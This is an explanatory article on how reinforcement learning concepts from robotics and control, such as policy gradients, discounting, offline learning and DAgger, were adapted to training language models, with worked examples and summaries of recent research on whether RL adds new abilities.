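# How reinforcement learning methods moved from robotics and control into language model training

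## Basic ideas of reinforcement learning and language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. For most of its history, the field focused on games and control, which means choosing inputs to steer a system such as a robot. Typical control tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, grasping an object, and walking. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developed separately as programs that predict text. Today every large developer of language models uses reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and most of the methods came from the older work on control and games. One of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human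 Feedback* that early applications of RLHF were often control problems.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of a control problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A complete definition also needs a distribution of starting states, $d_0$.

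For example, *Walker2D*, a test problem in the widely used software library Gymnasium, simulates a walking robot with a torso and two legs. The robot moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forward or backward but not sideways. Its state is a list of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, and nine speeds, including forward speed. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1, the torques (turning forces) that the motors apply at the hips, knees and ankles. The transition rule is a physics simulation that advances time by 0.008 seconds per step.

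The reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in meters per second, minus a small penalty for effort (0.001 times the sum of the squared torques). A run lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 meters, rises above 2 meters or tips by more than one radian, about 57 degrees. A robot that stands still for the whole run therefore earns about 1,000 points, and one that walks at two meters per second earns about 3,000. The reward has no term for legs or gait, so the learning algorithm has to find walking by itself, and it can get stuck on standing still because that already earns points at every step.

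"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The list includes speeds because joint angles alone do not show whether a leg is swinging forward or back. When the sensors do not measure something that matters, researchers call the process partially observed, and the robot's controller may need a memory of past observations.

### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. For the walker, the network usually takes in the 17 numbers and outputs the center of a bell curve for each torque, and the program draws the actual value from that curve. This randomness is how the robot tries new actions. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015)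 taught simulated robots to run with policies of somewhat more than 10,000 weights, while a modern language model has billions to trillions.

Running the policy produces a trajectory, one recorded sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the product of everything that had to happen along the way:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

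The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the trajectory, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (0.8 seconds, for the walker) counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, which is fine as long as trajectories end. Textbooks interpret $\gamma$ as a preference for early rewards. Schulman and colleagues wanted to maximize the undiscounted total, but they discounted rewards during learning because the effect of one action on distant rewards is hard to distinguish from the effects of all the other actions.

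The aim of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest possible expected return. Most methods get there with the help of value functions, which are estimates of the return to expect:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state when the policy $\pi$ acts from there on. The Q-function is the same thing with the first action fixed, and the policy takes over afterward. Their difference is the advantage:

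$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the walker is in mid-stride and the current policy collects an average of 250 more points from there. If one push of the ankle leads to an average of 262, its advantage is +12. If another makes the walker stumble and leads to an average of 180, its advantage is −70. The advantages in any state average to zero when each action is weighted by the probability that the policy chooses it.

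Value functions matter because rewards come late. A fall at step 300 may be the fault of a bad push at step 260, and working out which action deserves the blame is called the credit assignment problem. A good value function registers the damage at step 260, when the expected return drops. It can also be learned from single steps, without waiting for the end of a run, because values at neighboring moments have to agree:

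$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

One large family of methods is based on this equation. Q-learning, the best-known of them, replaces $V^\pi(s')$ with the highest Q-value available in the next state and trains a network until the two sides roughly match. It then takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it doesn't need a separate policy network.

### The policy gradient

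The other large family adjusts the policy directly. The obstacle is that the expected return depends on the physics of the robot's world, and outside a simulator nobody has an exact formula for that. The way around it starts from the trajectory probability above. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the only terms in the sum that contain the weights $\theta$ are the policy's own. When one differentiates with respect to $\theta$, the physics drops out. What remains is the policy gradient:

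$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the expected return over trajectories that the policy itself produces, so one can estimate it by running the robot and averaging the returns. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of the action just taken. The factor $\Psi_t$ is a single number that scores the action. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the answer to the question "how good was it?" The update makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Taking the logarithm divides each change by the action's current probability, which keeps common actions from becoming more likely just because they come up often.

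The crudest choice of $\Psi_t$ is the trajectory's total reward. For the walker this is nearly always positive, so the update makes nearly every action more likely, even stumbles, and only averaging over many runs separates good actions from bad ones. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return from that state, removes most of this noise. The expected gradient stays the same because the baseline depends only on the state, so it affects all actions equally and cancels out. Subtracting the baseline gives an estimate of the advantage, and Schulman and colleagues note that the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

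The true advantage is unknown, so it has to be estimated. One can use the returns of sampled runs, which give an unbiased but noisy estimate, or train a second network, the critic, to predict values. A critic reduces the noise, but its errors bias the estimate. Schulman and colleagues considered this bias more dangerous than noise because collecting more data does not remove it.

The basic algorithm is a short loop. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories, adds up the rewards that followed each action, subtracts the baseline, and changes the weights slightly in the direction given by the formula. It then discards the data and starts again, so training needs a lot of new data. Schulman and colleagues' three-dimensional two-legged robots needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of continuous practice, which is tolerable in a simulator but hard on a real machine. PPO and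 GRPO, the two policy gradient methods most common in language model training, keep this loop and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

### Whose experience the policy learns from

The loop just described is on-policy, meaning the data comes from the same policy that is learning. An off-policy method can also learn from data from an older version of the policy or from a different policy. Typically, the program stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it many times. Q-learning is off-policy because its equation holds for any recorded step, whichever policy chose the action.

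Offline reinforcement learning goes further and allows no new interaction. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the best possible policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions. They chose "offline" over "off-policy" because off-policy methods usually keep collecting data while they learn, and over "batch" because that word can mean either one fixed dataset or a series of fresh ones. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "offline" for the same reasons.

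Language model researchers have again loosened the meaning of "on-policy". In the control literature, on-policy data comes from exactly the current policy. Lambert explains in the RLHF Book's *Definitions* that people who train language models from preferences also call data on-policy if it came from a copy of the model saved before that training began. Two papers that report "on-policy" training may therefore describe rather different methods.

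Behavior cloning also learns from recordings, but it is ordinary supervised learning and uses no reward. Given recorded pairs of states and actions, say from a robot that already walks well, one trains the policy to make the recorded actions probable by maximizing the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the data. The gradient of that sum is the policy gradient with $\Psi_t$ fixed at 1 and with the demonstrator's trajectories in place of the policy's own. Because every weight is 1, a recorded stumble counts as much as a recorded stride, and an action becomes less probable only because probabilities must sum to one. The trained policy can normally do no better than match the demonstrator. Offline reinforcement learning may start from the same recordings, with rewards attached, but it aims to perform better than the recorded behavior. That requires estimating what would have happened if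 the robot had acted differently, which Levine and colleagues consider the central difficulty of the method.

### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text: a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. The model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To write, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete text $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

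$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this quantity, averaged over a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ texts. This is the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t -\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The token that actually came next adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. This loss is the behavior cloning objective, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and everyone who wrote the training text as the demonstrators.

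Pretraining applies the loss to very large text collections, mostly from the web. It gives the model most of its knowledge but does little to teach it how to respond to a question. Lambert shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush but continued with fragments of web-page text, including mentions of the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences and then stopped.

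Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but trains on chosen examples of prompts with good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which only the response tokens count toward the loss, so the model learns to produce answers given prompts, not to predict the prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows, with a reward based either on human judgments or on a program that checks the answer.

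The change of objective matters more than the change of data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce one particular response, token by token. Reinforcement learning scores a whole response that the model wrote itself, and can make that response less likely as well as more likely. At first, it also took little computing power compared with pretraining. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the underlying model. Developers have since put much more computing power into post-training.

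### Measuring how far a model has moved

Post-training changes a model's output probabilities, and developers often want to know by how much. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

One takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability in $P$. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

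Suppose a model can reply only "yes" or "no" to a prompt. Before reinforcement learning it gives each reply a probability of 0.5 ($Q$), and afterward it gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 ($P$). Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511. Because the order of the arguments matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

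The order of the two models determines which kinds of change produce a large divergence. If the original model says "yes" and "no" equally often, the divergence is only 0.69 even when the trained model always says "yes". If the original says "no" once in a thousand replies and the trained model says it half the time, the divergence is 2.76, four times as much. With the trained model first, the divergence is therefore small when that model drops some of the original's outputs and large when it often produces outputs the original almost never produced. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, as $Q$.

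The next-token loss also contains a KL divergence, but with the arguments reversed. The loss equals the divergence of the model from the true distribution of the text, plus a constant that measures how unpredictable the text is. Pretraining can reduce only the divergence, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

### Dates for orientation

Simulated walkers and similar robots became common benchmarks for reinforcement learning with neural networks in the mid-2010s. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human preferences to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, followed with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

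## How generating text differs from controlling a machine

Before one can apply reinforcement learning to a language model, one has to decide what counts as a state, an action and a reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the usual definitions. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition appends that token to the text:

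$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

An answer ends when the model generates a special end token or reaches a length limit. The reward is zero for every token except the last, whose reward is the score of the whole answer, $R(x, y)$, with no discounting.

The transition rule is deterministic and involves no physics. As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness lies in the model's choice of tokens. The process is also trivially Markov, because the state contains the entire history. As a result, the state grows with every token, and two different texts never count as the same state, even if they have reached the same point in a calculation.

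The table compares this process with the walking robot of the previous section.

| | Walking robot | Language model answering one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Physics, which a simulator approximates and a real machine complicates | Appending a token, known exactly |
| Resets | Instant in a simulator; on a real machine, someone may have to pick the robot up | Instant, from the prompt or from any point in an answer |
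| Actions | Six continuous torques | One token from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 150,000 |
| Reward | At every step | Usually once, after the last token |
| Horizon | At most 1,000 steps | From a few tokens to tens of thousands |
| Cost of a trial | Little in a simulator; time, wear and possible damage on a real machine | Computing time, which grows with the length of the answer, plus the cost of judging it |
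| Starting policy | Usually random weights, so the robot falls over | A pretrained model that already writes fluent text |

A motor torque of 0.51 has almost the same effect as one of 0.50, but tokens have no such natural order, and replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer. A walking robot's run ends when the robot falls or time runs out, whereas a language model's own output determines when it stops, so training can change the length of the trajectories. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a conversation of several turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the famous successes at Go and the video game StarCraft II.

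### One choice or many

The same problem can be described more simply as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, and then the interaction ends. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF this way, with the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action. *CPGD* (2025) presents both descriptions and drops the transition rule from the whole-answer version, since nothing follows the answer in a single exchange.

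For the policy gradient, the two descriptions give the same update. Take an answer of two tokens. Its probability is the product of two token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

The token-by-token update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the return from that token onward. With one reward $R$ at the end and no discount, every return equals $R$, so the update is $R$ times the sum of these gradients. That sum is the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, so the bandit, which treats the answer as a single action, gives exactly the same update.

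Suppose a model answers 7 × 8 by writing one digit per token. It writes "5" first with probability 0.6 and then "6" with probability 0.5, so it answers 56 with probability 0.3. The model has one weight for each digit, equal to the log-odds of writing the right one. The gradient of each right digit's log-probability with respect to its weight is one minus its probability, which is 0.4 for the first digit and 0.5 for the second. If the model writes 56 and earns a reward of 1, the update computed digit by digit is (0.4, 0.5). Differentiating the log-probability of the whole answer gives the same update.

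The tokens' separate contributions are still meaningful. A perfect critic would put the expected reward at 0.3 before the answer, 0.5 after the "5" and 1 after the "6". The advantages are then 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, the reward minus the baseline of 0.3. Using these advantages changes the update for any single answer but not the average update over many answers, and it reduces noise. The bandit description leaves out this possibility. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes it for allowing no feedback on individual tokens, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the single score with token-level rewards. The problem is also still hard when described as a bandit, because with 128,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{5107}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, too many for any method to try each one and record its reward.

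A discount breaks the equality. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first digit of 56 has a return of 0.9 and the second a return of 1, so the first gets less credit for the same success. This hardly matters for two tokens, but reasoning models can produce answers of 10,000 tokens, and such lengths are not unusual. A discount factor of 0.99 would then leave the first token with $0.99^{9999}$ of the final reward, or about 2 parts in $10^{44}$. Training would mainly change how the model chooses the last few hundred tokens and have almost no effect on the beginning, where it chooses its approach to the problem. The same factor works for the walker because it receives rewards at every step and a push mostly affects the next second or two.

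Nearly all training software for language models therefore sets $\gamma$ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. A milder discount would work, since a $\gamma$ of 0.9999 still leaves 37% of the reward after 10,000 tokens. It would also favor short answers, because a correct answer would earn more the sooner it ended. Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple, little-studied way to control length.

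The equality also holds only if the answers come from the current policy. In practice, one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two produce slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. The standard correction multiplies each sample by the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For a whole answer, this ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If every token is 1% more likely under one policy, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 21,000 and outweighs the rest of the batch. Correcting each token separately keeps the weights close to 1, but Han and Hu show that the result is the gradient of a different objective, which approximates the true one only while the two policies are close.

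### When something replies

The bandit description fails once other people or programs add to the text. If a model asks a user a question, the next state depends on what the user says. Clay and colleagues leave conversations out of their experiments for this reason. Tools have the same effect. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model with a search engine has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality, so it cannot choose all its words in advance. It needs a policy in the full sense, one that specifies a response to each possible reply.

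The policy gradient still works because the probability of a user's or program's reply, given the preceding text, does not depend on the model's weights. It therefore drops out of the gradient, as the walker's physics did, and only the tokens that the model wrote contribute. But several of the conveniences in the table are lost. A developer can restart a written answer from any token, but cannot return a human user to an earlier point in a conversation, and a program may have changed something outside the text by deleting a file or sending an email. Trials also become slower and more expensive. In these respects, training a model to use tools is closer to robotics than training it to answer exam questions is.

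### Matching text and maximizing a score

Pretraining and reinforcement learning have different optimal policies. Suppose that 90% of the web pages that state the product of 7 and 8 say 56, while the rest contain errors. A model that minimizes the next-token loss will write 56 in 90% of cases and reproduce the errors in the other 10%. A model that maximizes a reward for correct answers will always write 56. When many answers are equally good, as with the opening of a story, minimizing the next-token loss preserves the variety of the training text, whereas a model trained on a reward can earn the maximum by writing the same good opening every time.

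The objectives also differ in how strongly they act on rare answers. If only one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the expected reward is simply the probability $P$ of that answer. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta P = P \, \nabla_\theta \log P$$

Supervised training on the same answer follows $\nabla_\theta \log P$. The average reinforcement learning update is therefore the supervised update multiplied by the probability that the model finds the answer by itself. This helps explain why some researchers regard GRPO as close to supervised learning on filtered answers. For 7 × 8, that probability is 0.3. For an answer that the model writes once in a million attempts, it is one millionth, and nearly every batch will contain no successes and nothing to learn from. Supervised training avoids this problem but requires someone to supply the answer.

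### Exploration from a pretrained start

A walking robot can explore by varying its torques at random, because a slightly different push produces a slightly different stride, and the reward reflects the difference within a few steps. A language model that chose tokens at random would produce gibberish and receive no reward. Language models instead explore by sampling from their own probabilities, which pretraining has concentrated on plausible text.

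Developers can adjust how varied the samples are with a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's score for each token by this number before converting the scores to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Yang and colleagues note that sampling isn't a systematic search, and that the chance of sampling a complete solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time will make no mistakes in about 1.2% of its attempts.

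Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by training four small models from Alibaba's Qwen family to write the line from *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates. The task is artificial, but it let them measure the probability of success precisely before and after training. They also altered the starting models, using supervised training on the quotation to make it more likely in one version of each model and training against it to reduce its probability to practically zero in another.

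With a sparse reward, the model received points only if its output contained the complete quotation. With a dense reward, it received partial credit based on how few single-character edits were needed to turn its output into the quotation. The researchers then repeated the comparison on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, which asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. For this problem, a second language model provided the dense reward by giving credit for five intermediate steps. The results for the unaltered models were as follows.

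| Model and task | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The versions that had already practiced the quotation started at 8% to 43% and reached 92% to 100% with the sparse reward. The versions trained against it stayed at zero. The starting rate needed varies by task, since 3.5% was enough for the quotation but 3.9% was not for the mathematics problem.

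Clay and colleagues argue convincingly that the sparse reward causes the failures. They also conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behavior with "vanishing support" in the starting model, but this goes further than their results. In the two cases where the dense reward clearly worked, the starting success rates were about one in 200 and one in 25, which are low but not close to vanishing. When the quotation never appeared in 10,000 samples, the dense reward failed too. The most suggestive case is the AIME model trained against the right answer. It never recovered the answer, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five steps or for giving a known wrong answer that was off by one. The dense reward was also unusually good, because the researchers designed it for a single problem whose solution they knew.

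### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A pretrained language model can already solve some problems some of the time, so better scores after training could mean either that it has gained new abilities or that it uses old ones more reliably. This question rarely comes up in robotics, where a robot that starts with random weights cannot walk, so training has clearly added the ability.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's accuracy from the range of problems it can solve at all. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large $k$ estimates the range. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to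 zero. Accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the final answer or running software tests. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

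With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 difficult grade-school problems that the starting model had solved, at least one solution was valid. They also tested distillation, supervised training on the answers of a stronger model, and found that it raised the whole pass@k curve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that distillation can add new ones. The paper, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, suggests that better exploration or interaction over several turns might let reinforcement learning add new solutions too.

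The conclusion depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof, so the question only makes sense for a realistic number of attempts. By their standard, the rescues in the Clay experiment do not count as new abilities, because a model that writes the quotation 0.48% of the time has a 99% chance of writing it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

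Later work on released models mostly supports them. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reasoning models with the models they started from before reinforcement learning. When the limit on answer length was tight, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished before the limit, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they were allowed longer answers. With a generous limit, the gains came from answering correctly more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reported a smaller test on 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

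Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best counterexample in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a game in which it rewrites strings of letters by fixed rules, for instance replacing "dff" with "b". They generated all the training data, so they knew what the model had seen. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce long strings to a single letter, with a reward only for the final letter and a limit of 256 tokens. Solutions to the hardest problems exceeded that limit if the model applied one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the model before reinforcement learning solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model solved problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, a kind of step that never appeared in its pretraining data.

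Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the token limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. Because the obstacle was again a token limit, this is partly the finishing effect that Yang measured, but here finishing required steps that the starting model almost never wrote. Reinforcement learning still built these steps from what the model had learned in earlier training. When the pretraining data for the letter game contained few sequences of consecutive reductions, reinforcement learning did not reliably produce the merged steps.

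Reinforcement learning might also be expected to give models new abilities when they use tools. Zhai and colleagues tested this with a search engine and 200 training questions. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, reinforcement learning raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap with supervised training on the same questions was larger. The supervised model solved only 73, and nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement learning model, while one was solved only by the supervised model. On mathematics without tools, the number solved was still 84 after reinforcement learning.

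The evidence fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the effect of training depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model already solves a type of problem, training mainly makes it more reliable. On problems near the limit of its ability, training may combine partial skills into new ones. Most of these experiments used open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so they provide little evidence of how far the much larger models of 2026 can improve with longer training.

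### Bringing back a compact state

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) instead attributes the limit that Yue and colleagues observed to the ever-growing state. A chess program needs only the current position (with a few details such as castling rights), because the moves that led there don't affect which continuations are possible. A language model that sees only a list of moves has to learn this separately for each of the many move orders that lead to the same position.

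The first demonstration uses a combination lock, a standard toy problem. The program has to choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. A small network that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while a network that saw only its past actions had not learned it after 800,000.

They then trained language models on three puzzles: Sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse; and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. One version of the model saw the starting board and the moves so far, another saw all the boards and moves, and a third saw only the current board. All of them had a short period of supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward only for solving the puzzle. For Qwen3-4B, the average success rates were:

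| Puzzle | Starting board and moves | All boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement on Sokoban and Futoshiki came from showing the model the current board, and removing the move history helped further. Training with the current board raised pass@128 on Futoshiki from 11% to 85%, so reinforcement learning clearly went beyond what the starting model could do on this puzzle. Pass@128 reached only 7% with the list of moves. On harder puzzles than those in training, the model given the current board solved 32% of the Sokoban problems and 43% of the Futoshiki problems, while the model given the moves solved none.

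Yuan and Xie also give a theoretical reason. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of moves, and a learner that treats each history as a separate state needs enough data to cover them. There can be far fewer distinct boards. However, the method needs a way to compute the next state. The puzzle program did this during training, and a second language model predicted the next board in the tests. The theoretical bound on the loss from that model's mistakes grows with the cube of the number of moves, so its predictions have to be accurate in long tasks.

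In this comparison, the models had to output each move without any written reasoning. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because a model that may reason in writing often works out future boards in its text, which gives it much of the same information. The version with only the moves was therefore at a disadvantage that an ordinary reasoning model would not have, so the gains for such a model would probably be smaller.

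Outside puzzles, the difficulty is deciding what belongs in the state. For a programming task, Yuan and Xie propose the current code together with the latest error messages and test results. A long conversation has no such obvious choice. Yang and colleagues describe systems that keep the state short by periodically replacing earlier turns with a summary. But if the summary omits something that matters later, the process becomes partially observed, as it is for a robot with a missing sensor.

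## Imitation learning and accumulating errors

Next-token training is a form of behavior cloning, so the model only practices continuing recorded text. Language researchers call this teacher forcing because the training program always supplies the correct preceding text, whatever the model would have written. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) spelled out the equivalence between next-token training and behavior cloning. By then, roboticists had a remedy for a problem they had known about for over a decade, that cloned policies can do much worse in use than in training.

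### Why a cloned driver leaves the road

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording contains almost no examples of steering back from the edge. When a policy cloned from the recording makes a small error, it ends up in a position the recording doesn't cover and is then more likely to make another error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed these compounding errors in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

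A second paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), gives two examples. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a linear policy learned to predict the joystick position from the image. The cloned policy kept falling off the track. More laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of what to do there.

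### The error bounds

Suppose a cloned policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with probability about $\epsilon$ at each, and can spoil up to $T$ steps after it.

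In a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the policy would make one mistake on average if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The bound allows 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, so it guarantees nothing. Real tasks usually produce far fewer mistakes than the bound allows, but Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which one wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until another error happens to cancel it. With the same numbers, the policy makes about 284 mistakes on average.

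The remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings by behavior cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the program records the situations it gets into.
3. For each of these situations, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
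5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a number of times, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take over for some steps so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger's bound grows only linearly with the length of the task:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the middle term is 1 if a mistake adds cost only on the step where it happens, and 10 if the expert needs about ten steps to recover. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as 1,000, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

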